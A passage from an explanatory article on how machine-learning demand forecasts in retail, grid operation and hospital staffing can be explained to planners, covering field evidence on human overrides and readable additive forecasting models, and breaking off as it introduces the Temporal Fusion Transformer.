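# Explaining machine-learning demand forecasts to the people who act on them

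## Demand forecasts, the people who use them and what they want explained

A demand forecast predicts how much of something people will want at a given place and time, such as bottles of water in one shop on Saturday, megawatts in one region at six tomorrow evening, or patients at one emergency department overnight. Retailers, grid operators, hospitals and manufacturers use these forecasts to plan, and many of the forecasts now come from machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data instead of following rules that a person wrote down. The people who act on the forecasts seldom built the models. They can accept a forecast or override it, which means changing it before anyone uses it. To choose well, they need some idea of where the forecast came from, which is hard to get from a black-box model, one whose computation is too complex for its users to follow.

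Researchers explain forecasts in two broad ways. Some build forecasting models whose parts a planner can read directly. Others run a separate procedure on a finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation, which may divide the forecast among its inputs, show what the model would have forecast under other conditions, or give the reasons in a few sentences. Because a separate procedure produces the explanation, it may not match what the model did, which would make it a poor basis for a planner's decisions.

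### From a forecast to an order, a schedule or a roster

Stock ordering is a clear example of how a forecast becomes a decision. In the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, entrants placed weekly orders for 599 store-product pairs. Deliveries took two weeks, so goods ordered at the end of one week went on sale at the start of the third week after it. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which forecast sales for each of the next three weeks. It subtracted the first two weeks' forecasts from the stock on hand and in transit to estimate how much would be left when the new order arrived. The target for the third week was that week's forecast plus a safety buffer. The entry ordered the difference between the target and the expected stock, or nothing if the expected stock already met the target.

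The costs determined the size of the buffer. A lost sale cost 1 per unit and a unit left over cost 0.2 a week, so the best stock target covers demand with probability 1 / (1 + 0.2), about 83 per cent. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, that means stocking 0.97 standard deviations above the forecast. Total costs were 13.2 per cent below those of the competition's benchmark, which combined a moving average with four weeks' cover. In many supermarkets, people still do this arithmetic by hand. According to *Flowr* (2026), a study of supermarket supply chains, procurement staff combine forecasts with stock levels, delivery times and minimum order quantities, and category managers approve the result.

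Electricity grids work to a shorter horizon (how far ahead a forecast looks). Transmission system operators, which run high-voltage networks, must match generation to load (the demand for power) at all times, and use day-ahead forecasts to decide where to run generators in each hour of the next day. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, studied this with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which serves some 42 million people in 15 US states. MISO judges its forecasters on the forecast produced at 2 p.m. the day before. A forecast that is too high commits generators nobody needs, and one that is too low risks a shortfall. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) gives this difference as the reason to score the two errors separately. In the control room, a human operator reviews the forecast and corrects it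 for whatever the model misses, sometimes with little time and high stakes.

Hospitals plan nurse staffing in two stages. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in an emergency department where managers set the basic nurse schedule six weeks ahead, when they knew little more than the day of the week and the hour. A second forecast, made the day before each shift, also used the number of patients already in the department and the weather. Each day before noon, nursing leaders received an email with the forecast, a recommended number of nurses and links for reporting whether they had followed it. If the recommendation exceeded the schedule, they tried to recruit extra nurses at a higher rate of pay. When they did not follow the recommendation, it was usually because they could not find enough nurses.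 Staffing cost about $162 an hour less than in the preceding weeks, after adjustment for patient numbers and other conditions, while average waits rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.55 hours. The study compares one hospital before and after the change, so other changes may account for part of the saving.

English hospitals use a similar tool at larger scale. It forecasts admissions three weeks ahead by age group, so that staff can plan children's beds separately (NHS England, *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*). In late 2025 it had 170 active users a month across 50 organisations (UK government, *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*).

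### What goes into a modern model

All these models start from past demand. Szabłowski's inputs include sales in each of the last four weeks, sales at the same time a year earlier, and averages and measures of spread over recent months. Alenezi, Sameh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, built 183 inputs for predicting hourly arrivals at one department in Madinah, including past arrivals, the time of day, weekends and public holidays. Past sales don't always reflect what customers wanted, though. In about one in ten weekly records in the VN2 data, the product was out of stock, so recorded sales were zero whatever the demand. Szabłowski treated those weeks as missing.

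A covariate is any input other than past demand, such as price, promotion, weather or a holiday. Some covariates, like the number of people who walked past the shop, are known only afterwards. The planner knows others in advance, like next month's promotion calendar, so the forecast for the days ahead can take them into account.

Developers also tend to train one model on many series together, where a series is the demand history of one product in one store or of one area of a grid. The model can then apply seasonal patterns from other products to a slow-selling one. But it may forecast poorly when new products join the range. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, kept a fifth of the items out of training. A standard tree-based model then forecast only 66 to 93 per cent of those items' actual sales, mostly because it used each item's label as an input and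 had not seen these labels before. A planner who knows that an item is new therefore has reason to suspect that the forecast is too low.

Three families of model are common in demand forecasting. Boosted decision trees are the proven method in retail. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the inputs (is there a promotion, did the store sell more than 50 last week) that ends in a number. Boosting fits hundreds of small trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The leading entries in M5, a public competition on forecasting Walmart sales, used LightGBM, a popular program of this kind. A person can easily read one tree, but not hundreds of them.

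Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, cut the sales history into segments. For each segment, their attention layers compute a weighted mix of the others, with weights that depend on the data. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, one of the models Iyer and Dabbeeru compare, trains on the retailer's own sales and takes planned prices and promotions as inputs.

A time-series foundation model is usually a transformer too, but its developers pretrain it on a large and varied collection of series. It can then forecast a new series from that series' own history with no further training. Researchers generally call this zero-shot forecasting (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026). Google's TimesFM-3, introduced in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026). Two months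 later the French company Mistral released Timestral, which it pretrained only on artificial series and which now ranks first on three public benchmarks (*Timestral*, 2026). Staff of the sports retailer Decathlon told a conference in May 2026 that they already use one such model, Chronos-2, in their production forecasting.

Jain and Sen illustrate the use of covariates with an ice cream example. Given a promotion calendar along with past sales, TimesFM-3 raises its forecast by about 20 per cent on each promotion day. The network calculates this increase afresh from the history it receives, so a user can't look up the promotion effect in the model. Blending models makes the effect even harder to find. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's comparison, the simple average of LightGBM and a neural network had the lowest error in 22 of 27 cases, so a planner's forecast may well be the average of two black-box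 models.

Such comparisons use a few error measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction, in the units of the forecast. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. For example, four Saturdays with misses of 10, 10, 10 and 50 bottles give an MAE of 20 and an RMSE of about 26. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by that of a simple benchmark, such as repeating last week's value, so a score below 1 means the forecast beat the benchmark. Triebe and colleagues' own model scored a MASE of 0.58 against a benchmark that repeats the load of 48 hours earlier.

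A forecast with low error does not guarantee full shelves, so *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) runs every method's forecasts through the same restocking rule and counts how many customer orders can be filled completely.

### Bottled water on a Saturday

An invented model, small enough to work by hand, makes the questions about explanation easier to pin down. A store forecasts its Saturday sales of bottled water as follows:

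forecast = 20 + 0.8 × (last Saturday's sales) + 30 if there is a promotion + 10 if it is hot + 20 more if both

Last Saturday the store sold 100 bottles, so the first terms give 20 + 80 = 100. The rest of the forecast depends on the promotion and the weather.

| | Not hot | Hot |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 100 | 110 |
| Promotion | 130 | 160 |

The forecast is 160 bottles with a promotion and hot weather. Suppose the store expects to have 60 bottles left and follows Szabłowski's rule, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the forecast. Its stock target is about 172 bottles, so it orders 112. If a manager overrides the forecast with 130, the order drops to 81.

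It is easy to see why this model gives 160. A boosted-tree model could produce the same four numbers using several hundred trees, but its user would see only the 160.

### What planners and operators ask

Zhu, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, interviewed demand planners, the staff who turn forecasts into supply plans, and sorted their needs into seven objectives. Their conclusions emphasize two of these, knowing why the model made a prediction and knowing how the prediction would change if an input changed. Many planners have a hunch about what drives sales and want to test it. Some want control over the model itself. The interviews were unstructured and the paper does not report how many there were, so they are better evidence of what planners may want than of how common each wish is.

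Grid operators have a narrower list. Triebe and colleagues argue that an operator who must decide whether to adjust a forecast needs a simple model, a clear account of how much each input adds in the current situation, and a measure of uncertainty specific to that situation. They therefore rule out many of the most accurate deep-learning models. In the water example, combining the two lists with the daily routine of rerunning forecasts gives five questions.

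- Why 160? The formula answers with its terms, although the 20 bottles for promotion and heat together belong to neither alone.
- Why did yesterday's run give 130? Overnight the weather forecast turned hot, which added 10 and also set off the extra 20. In Hu and colleagues' emergency department a change of this kind between the two runs decides how many extra nurses the hospital calls in.
- What happens if we cancel the promotion? The what-if forecast, the model's output with one input changed and the others kept, is 110. The drop is 50 bottles, though the promotion's own term is 30.
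- How sure is it? The formula has no answer. Some models give a range as well as a number: TimesFM-3 supplies nine levels, from one that demand should exceed nine times in ten to one that it should exceed only one time in ten.
- Should I change it? That depends on what the manager knows and the model does not. If the shelf was empty by noon last Saturday and customers would have bought 125 bottles, the model started from the wrong figure, and the right one gives 180.

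### Four premises behind the hope that explanations help

Zhu and colleagues call trust and better decisions "natural derivations from good explanations". They draw on earlier work on explainable AI, in which an explanation improves the user's mental picture of the system, this builds trust, and trust improves performance. For a demand forecast, this sequence holds only if four conditions are met, and each can fail even when the others are met.

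The explanation has to match what the model computed, a property researchers call faithfulness. A chart that credits 40 of the 160 bottles to the heat is unfaithful, since heat never accounts for more than 30 in the formula. A planner may well like the chart anyway, because everyone knows that hot days sell water. Agreement with what people already believe is a different property, called plausibility. Zhu and colleagues define an explanation as something that should be useful, trustworthy, understandable and helpful to performance, and two of these four criteria include meeting the user's expectations. They list faithfulness in their literature survey, under the name fidelity, but do not include it in the four criteria, so an unfaithful chart that pleased planners could meet most of them.

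The model's computation, in turn, has to reflect what causes demand to change. Perhaps the store always promotes water on holiday weekends, when it would have sold more anyway. The model can then forecast well, and the explanation can report the model's terms exactly, even though cancelling the promotion would reduce sales by far fewer than 50 bottles. This is a problem for a planner deciding whether to cancel the promotion, but not for one who only wants to check the forecast's arithmetic. Iyer and Dabbeeru give the same caution about their own estimate of the sales that promoted products take from neighbouring products, because retailers do not assign promotions at random.

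Staff also have to read the explanation correctly. A manager who sees "promotion: +30" may conclude that cancelling the promotion would lower the forecast by 30 bottles. It would lower it by 50, because 20 more come from the promotion combined with another input. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added, would split that shared 20 evenly and credit the promotion with 40. Each number is a correct answer to a slightly different question, and the screen rarely shows which one.

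Last, staff have to override the bad forecasts and leave the good ones alone. Understanding the model does not guarantee this, since a manager who knows the formula may still add 20 bottles to a forecast that needed none. Triebe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where all four premises would hold. After a hurricane has cut off part of the network, an operator with a separate forecast for each substation can see exactly how much the disconnected ones add to the regional total and subtract it. Their experiments measure forecast accuracy and do not include operators making adjustments.

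## When staff should override a forecast, and when they do

An override helps when it brings the forecast closer to actual sales. If a manager raises the water forecast from 160 bottles to 190, the change helps only if the store sells more than 175, the midpoint between the two numbers. A manager can therefore be right that a forecast is too low and still make it worse. If the store sells 170 bottles, the override increases the error from 10 bottles to 20.

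A competent model usually makes better use of past sales, prices and weather than a person looking at a chart. An override should therefore help only when the person knows something relevant to demand that the model does not take into account. *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, recommends adjusting forecasts only in that case. Attempts to correct a pattern that the model seems to have missed tend to reduce accuracy, because people see patterns in random variation.

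### Broken legs and double counting

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of useful outside knowledge in 1954. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Researchers now use "broken leg" for any rare and decisive fact that a model has no input for. For the water store, it might be a Friday notice telling residents to boil their tap water. The store's formula uses only last Saturday's sales, promotion and heat, so it still gives 160, and a manager who has read the notice has good reason to go higher. The manager has to guess how much higher, unless the store kept records from an earlier notice.

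Double counting is the opposite mistake. A planner remembers that water is on promotion and raises the forecast from 160 bottles to 190, although the 160 already includes the promotion. Under the ordering rule from the previous section, the order rises from 112 bottles to 143. The change makes the forecast worse unless sales exceed 175, the midpoint between 160 and 190. If the model is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation that the rule assumes, about 12.6 bottles, sales exceed 175 on roughly one such Saturday in eight.

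Many cases lie between the two. Suppose a rival shop closed a month ago, and the formula has no term for rivals. If the closure raised last Saturday's sales from 80 bottles to 100, the forecast has already risen by 16, because the formula carries over 0.8 of last Saturday's sales. A planner who adds 20 for the closure counts most of its effect twice. Or the model may record only whether there is a promotion, while the planner knows that this one is half price and the usual one is 10% off. The planner then has new information only about how this promotion differs from the usual one.

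### What happened when planners changed the numbers

Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin led the best-known field study of overrides. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), written with colleagues, covers some 66,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, followed in 2009. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of medicines, food and cleaning products) that forecast monthly, and one was a national retailer that forecast weekly. For each forecast, the researchers had the software's number, the final number after staff review, and actual sales. The software mostly extended past sales forward and had no input for promotions, so staff often had information the software lacked.

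The manufacturers' staff changed 61 to 92 per cent of the forecasts, depending on the company. The retailer's staff changed 8 per cent in one product group and 14 per cent in another, possibly because they had less time, with four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. The table gives the results by direction of the change. Its error measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of actual sales.

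| Overrides | Number | MAPE before | MAPE after | In the wrong direction | Right direction, but too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% | 32.0% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 32.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% | 33.2% |

Downward overrides worked well, but upward ones did not. At the manufacturers, the two together lowered the MAPE by 3.6 points. Downward overrides alone would have lowered it by about 9 points over the same set of forecasts.

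The MAPE exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward changes. A forecast of 200 against sales of 50 counts as a 300 per cent miss, while a forecast of 50 against sales of 200 counts as only 75 per cent, so a few forecasts raised far too high can dominate the average. The manufacturers' median miss on the forecasts they raised fell a little, from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent. But the share of changes in the wrong direction does not depend on the error measure, and it was higher for upward changes at both kinds of company.

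The manufacturers' larger upward changes were also more reliable, with 74 per cent going in the right direction, against 55 per cent of the smaller ones. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) attribute this to staff making a large change only when they have solid information, because senior managers may ask questions if it goes wrong. They attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They found no evidence that staff had instead expected real increases too early.

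The retailer's figures have a different explanation. Its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, so they might raise a forecast of 500 to 550. They still called the result a forecast, and a colleague could easily mistake it for expected sales. This can lead to another kind of double counting. If the water manager raises 160 to 172 to be safe, and the ordering rule then adds its own buffer, the store orders 125 bottles when 112 would be enough.

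Many machine-learning systems already include promotions and weather, which changes the case for overriding their forecasts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI provider's system made for a large European retailer in 2019, one for each product, store and day. Planners changed about 5 per cent of them. Price, freshness and discounts most influenced which forecasts they changed, and they intervened more often on very expensive products. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate, the same pattern as in the British companies.

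On average the changes did not improve accuracy. Only half of them helped, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account of the study from KLU, the researchers' university. Chance would produce about the same result, because if a forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, a small change in either direction helps nearly half the time. The account's explanation is that planners tended to adjust for weather or a discount that the system had already included. When they had knowledge that the system could not have, such as a local event or a competitor's action, their chance of improving the forecast rose above 70 per cent.

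Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Overrides typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. The researchers found weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. More often, forecasters seemed to respond to cues that had little or no bearing on demand.

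All these studies compare forecasts that staff chose to change, and they measure error rather than money. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha avoided both limits in an experiment at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's tool forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal from the shelves. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, with the researchers assigning stores at random.

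*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. They lost money on mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range, but raised profitability by more than 23 per cent on parts new to the market. New parts have little sales history for a tool to learn from, but buyers talk to manufacturers, who see early demand first because they supply car dealers while vehicles are under warranty (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021). The buyers were deciding only whether to stock a part, which is simpler than setting a number. Still, this is the strongest evidence that broken-leg knowledge makes overrides profitable, and that people also override a great deal without it.

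The value of an override also depends on how far ahead the forecast is and how uncertain demand is. In a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that human changes helped most at long horizons with low uncertainty and were least likely to help at short horizons with high uncertainty.

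### Reacting to errors, and to the label "AI"

People often judge a model by its latest miss. In a conference abstract on the 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and Goodwin name a large error in the previous forecast as one prompt for an override. But a single miss is poor evidence that a model needs correcting. Even if the water model is right on average and has the standard deviation assumed earlier, it will miss by 20 bottles or more on about one Saturday in nine, and a manager who changes the next forecast in response is reacting to chance.

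Staff seem to react more strongly to poor forecasts when they believe the forecasts come from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. With both systems, managers lowered forecasts that ran too high and raised those that ran too low. But they made larger adjustments after poor performance by AI than after equally poor performance by a traditional model.

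The researchers call this a violated expectation. People think AI has more data and more complex methods, so its errors disappoint them more. The laboratory results are stronger evidence than the field data, because the retailer changed its forecasting method and the method's name together. Encouragingly, the retailer's staff noticed when the algorithm improved and made smaller adjustments. Rebekah Brau, one of the researchers, warns that overreaction could make stock levels more volatile, which would raise costs and leave more shelves empty.

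Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm that forecasts better than people do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that seeing an algorithm make mistakes strengthens this tendency, even when people have also seen humans make larger ones. Their participants thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to the rule.

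In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether giving people some control over a model's forecasts reduces their aversion to using it. They asked 288 people to estimate how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants learned that a statistical model was available and that it missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the group that had to choose between the model's unchanged estimates and their own, 32 per cent chose the model. In the group that could move each of the model's estimates by up to 10 points, 76 per cent chose it, and they moved the estimates by less than 5 points on average. The groups with some control also made more accurate forecasts, largely because more of them used the model.

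In a further experiment, people's willingness to use the model did not depend on how much they could change its forecasts. The participants were mostly young adults estimating test scores, so the percentages may not apply to planners who see the same products every week. Companies might still tolerate small overrides that don't improve accuracy, because they do little harm and staff who could not make them might stop using the model altogether.

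### Overrides that have nothing to do with accuracy

Staff override some forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. SAS's *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast* (2015) describes how executives may want a forecast to match their expectations, or may treat it as a target for the sales team. Staff also face different consequences for errors, so a manager who is blamed for empty shelves has a reason to forecast high, while a salesperson whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a reason to forecast low. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study of a multinational in which 92 per cent of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

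Staff may also change a number to show that they have looked at it. Fildes and Goodwin compare the smallest changes to a calling card. A consultant told them that people at review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they discuss first, then accept the later ones once they have made enough changes to justify the meeting. The pharmaceutical company in their study held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. In an article for the journal Foresight's collection *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, Dilek Önkal and M. Sinan Gönül write that forecasters and the people they serve both seem to see adjustment as a sign of caring about the forecast.

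Explaining the model can do little about these problems. A sales director who wants a forecast of 200 because that is the target already understands that the model forecast 160. The remedies are organisational, such as keeping the target separate from the forecast or asking whether a small change to the forecast would alter any decision.

### What an explanation would have to do

When the aim is accuracy, the field results point to two failures that an explanation could address. Planners adjust for effects the forecast already includes, and they override the wrong forecasts.

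To prevent double counting, an explanation has to show which information is already in the forecast. Besides the names of the inputs, the planner in the half-price example needs to see that the model received only "promotion: yes". The planner also needs the difference between the forecasts with and without the promotion, because the formula's promotion term, "+30", leaves out the 20 extra bottles the formula adds when a promotion coincides with heat. A planner who sees only that term and correctly expects the promotion to add 50 bottles may conclude that the model is 20 short and raise the forecast to 180.

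van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, argues that planners should be able to see what drives the forecast throughout the process of adjusting it. A simple way to use this would be to ask for the reason before accepting the change. A planner who selects "promotion" would then see that the forecast already contains 50 bottles for it. Recording reasons is also the first step that Fildes and Goodwin recommend against changes in the wrong direction. In their survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record them, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

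Some experimental evidence supports breaking the judgment into parts. *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) reports laboratory experiments, modelled on a British retailer, in which people reacted to over-optimistic statements about a product. When the software had them assess the background information piece by piece, they made fewer and smaller adjustments and forecast better. Separating the pieces also makes it easier to see which ones the model already has.

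An explanation should also signal when the model is likely to be wrong, because people do not always judge this well. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021), in *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, found that participants in a stock-price forecasting experiment relied on strong and weak algorithms to about the same degree. The managers McKinley and colleagues studied did better, but they could watch a system improve over time. A planner looking at one new product on one day has no such record. New products are an obvious case for a warning, given the car-parts result and the low forecasts for unfamiliar items in Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests.

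A useful signal would show staff why a forecast is uncertain, and prompt an override only when the model lacks information that a person might have. When the uncertainty comes from erratic demand, nobody can do much better than the model. Revilla and colleagues found that people were least likely to help when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, and the British overrides were less successful on products with erratic sales. A warning that a forecast is uncertain, without the reason, would not be enough and might do harm. A company can also build this distinction into its rules, as Chen, Jain and Karamshetty (2023) propose in *Algorithm-Human-Algorithm*. They would permit or prohibit revisions separately for each product in each store, since the value of a revision depends on planners' private information.

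Even clear information on the screen may not change what people do. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making unnecessary adjustments although the display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Researchers need to test whether showing users explanations of the model works better than showing them their own track record.

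## Forecasting models built to be readable, and what they cost in accuracy

The most direct way to show planners what a forecast contains is to build it from named parts, so that they read the calculation itself instead of a separate explanation. This may reduce accuracy, because a readable model can't combine its inputs in ways that hide the parts, even when a black-box model could lower its error by doing so. If the loss is small, a company may be able to use the readable model and avoid having to explain a black box.

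### Forecasts that are sums

The best-known readable forecaster is Meta's Prophet, which Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham described in 2018. It is an additive model, which means that it works out several parts separately and adds them up:

forecast = trend + season + events

The trend is a line whose slope can change at a few dates. The seasonal part is a set of repeating curves, such as one for the week and one for the year. The events part adds an amount for each holiday, and users can include other covariates such as promotions. Each part is a positive or negative amount in the units of the forecast.

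Suppose the water store replaces its formula with a model of this kind. For a hot Saturday with a promotion, the new model might show a trend of 80 bottles a day, 15 more for Saturday, 40 for the promotion and 20 for the heat, which makes 155. The old formula gave 160. The two differ because the additive model has a single number for the promotion, whatever the weather, while the formula adds 20 extra bottles when promotion and heat coincide. If sales really follow the formula, and the training data contain equally many Saturdays of each kind, the best that a purely additive model can do is this:

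| Saturday | Formula | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither promotion nor heat | 100 | 95 |
| Heat only | 110 | 115 |
| Promotion only | 130 | 135 |
| Both | 160 | 155 |

The additive model's simplicity makes it miss by 5 bottles every time. The usual fix is to add a part for the pair "promotion and heat together", which brings the error back to zero. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the hospital model from the first section, with 183 inputs, would have 16,653. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) explains that one standard method therefore fits the single-input parts first and then adds pairs one at a time, choosing those that reduce the remaining error most.

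In a generalized additive model, a type that statisticians have used since the 1980s, the forecast is a sum of curves, one for each input. The curve for price can be steep near the usual price and flat elsewhere. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced neural additive models, which pass each input through its own small neural network and add up the outputs. The user can plot the curve each network produces, even if the network is complicated.

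### Neural networks that choose the parts

N-BEATS, which Boris Oreshkin and colleagues published in 2020, applies a similar idea to a series' own history. In its readable version, one group of network layers can produce only a trend and another only a seasonal pattern. The trend layers output coefficients for a smooth curve such as a + bt + ct², where t is the time ahead, and the seasonal layers output coefficients for sine and cosine waves. The seasonal layers work on what remains of the history after the trend layers, and the model adds the two forecasts. Oreshkin and colleagues reported little loss of accuracy compared with an unrestricted version. The original design uses only past values of the series, so it can't show how much a promotion contributes to a forecast.

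Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, designed a model for retail that does. They call it HNAM, and its forecast is

forecast = level + (coefficient 1 × covariate 1) + (coefficient 2 × covariate 2) + …

One network estimates the level from the product's past sales and fixed attributes. A separate network for each covariate estimates its coefficient, which can differ by product, day and horizon. The user ranks the covariates in a hierarchy, and each coefficient may depend only on its own covariate and those lower down. Feddersen and Cleophas ranked them, from lowest to highest, as weekday, price, promotion and holiday. The weekday effect does not depend on promotions, but the promotion effect can depend on weekday and price, and the holiday effect on all the others.

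This solves the problem of the extra 20 bottles, but the order determines whether they are attributed to heat or to the promotion. The water forecast is 100 + 10 for heat + 50 for the promotion when heat is below promotion, and 100 + 30 for the promotion + 30 for heat when promotion is below heat. Both versions reproduce all four numbers in the formula exactly.

The first version is more useful to a planner who is thinking of cancelling the promotion. No other part of the sum depends on the highest covariate, so its displayed effect is exactly how much the forecast would drop without it. The second version and the formula's promotion term both understate the drop. Feddersen and Cleophas put the holiday highest in their hierarchy, but its part of the sum is zero on ordinary days, so on those days the promotion's displayed effect still equals how much the forecast would drop without it.

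HNAM is only partly readable, since a planner can see "promotion +50" but not why the network's output is 50. Feddersen and Cleophas accept this, and compare it with the way people give simple reasons for their decisions without being able to observe how their brains made them. The comparison is awkward because the psychological work they cite, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is known for showing that such reasons are often wrong. HNAM's explanations are better than that because its forecast is the sum of the parts it displays, so the last step of the calculation is fully visible.

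HNAM's structure also causes some errors. In one of the paper's examples, a day without a promotion fell between promotion days and sales stayed high. HNAM multiplied its promotion coefficient by zero for that day and missed the high sales, while a more flexible model forecast them accurately. The sum of the parts can also fall below zero. The researchers then replace the forecast with zero, so the displayed parts no longer add up to it.

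Other models multiply a baseline by a lift. In the world model that Iyer and Dabbeeru compared with boosted trees, a transformer summarises each item's history, but the output has these two readable parts. The baseline is the forecast at the regular price with nothing planned, and the lift is the factor by which the plan changes it. The water store's forecast would be 110 × 1.45, or about 160. By construction, the lift has no effect when nothing is planned, and the baseline stays the same when the plan changes. For one chain's data, the researchers then rescaled the forecasts for all the items in a store so that part of each promoted item's gain came from its neighbours. A planner there would also need to see the rescaling factor.

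### The same forecast with different parts

The parts of an additive model add up exactly to its forecast, but what each part means can remain ambiguous because training compares only the total with actual sales. Suppose the water store opened in January, and its Saturday sales rose from 100 bottles in February to 150 in July. One model could attribute the 50 extra bottles to the trend, as the new shop gains customers, and another to the season, as people drink more in summer. Both fit the past equally well and give almost the same forecast for next Saturday, but for December the first forecasts about 200 bottles and the second about 100. A manager might ask for a longer shelf after reading "trend +50" but not after reading "season +50".

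In the simplest version of the problem, a constant moves from one component to another without changing the forecasts. A trend of 80 and a Saturday effect of 15 give the same forecasts as a trend of 60 and a Saturday effect of 35, if every other day's effect also rises by 20. Developers settle this by convention, for example by requiring the seasonal effects to average zero over the week. HNAM sets one weekday's effect to zero, so its "+15 for Saturday" means 15 more than on that day.

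Conventions do not help when two parts of a model can produce the same effect. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) shows this with NeuralProphet, a neural successor to Prophet, on an artificial series with daily and weekly patterns. NeuralProphet builds the daily pattern from waves that last a day, half a day, a third of a day and so on, and the weekly pattern from waves that last a week, half a week and so on. The seventh weekly wave lasts exactly one day, so the model can add any amount of it to one pattern and subtract the same amount from the other without changing the forecast. The default settings avoid this by allowing only three weekly waves, but they gave a poor fit. With 400 waves for each pattern, the fit improved, but the two displayed curves swung wildly in opposite directions and cancelled out.

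Siems and colleagues add a penalty during training when the model's parts are correlated. With a moderate penalty, the model kept nearly all its accuracy and clearly separated the daily and weekly patterns. But the penalty does not always lead to the right answer. When the model had two identical inputs, the penalty made it use only one, chosen by chance. When the inputs were strongly but not perfectly correlated, the model more often picked the one that mattered.

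Zhang and colleagues consider this a limit of the whole approach. They generated data in which the target depended on three inputs, one of which was closely related to a fourth. A neural additive model trained on the three correct inputs had an RMSE of 0.528. When they replaced the related input with the fourth, the RMSE was 0.539, although the model's explanation of what mattered had changed. Random noise alone produced an error of about 0.5, so a forecaster would hardly notice the difference. They suggest showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one.

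Retail data contain many closely related inputs. If a product's price falls only during promotions, a model can attribute the extra sales to the price, the promotion or any mixture of the two. Feddersen and Cleophas warn that the price effect may even have the wrong sign. The display is still faithful, since the model does add the numbers on the screen. But a planner who wants to learn what drives demand should trust a part only if it stays much the same when the model is retrained, and even then it may not be a cause.

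### Weights instead of amounts

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network designed to use every kind of retail input and still show which ones mattered. The TFT has two displays, one for inputs and one for past dates.

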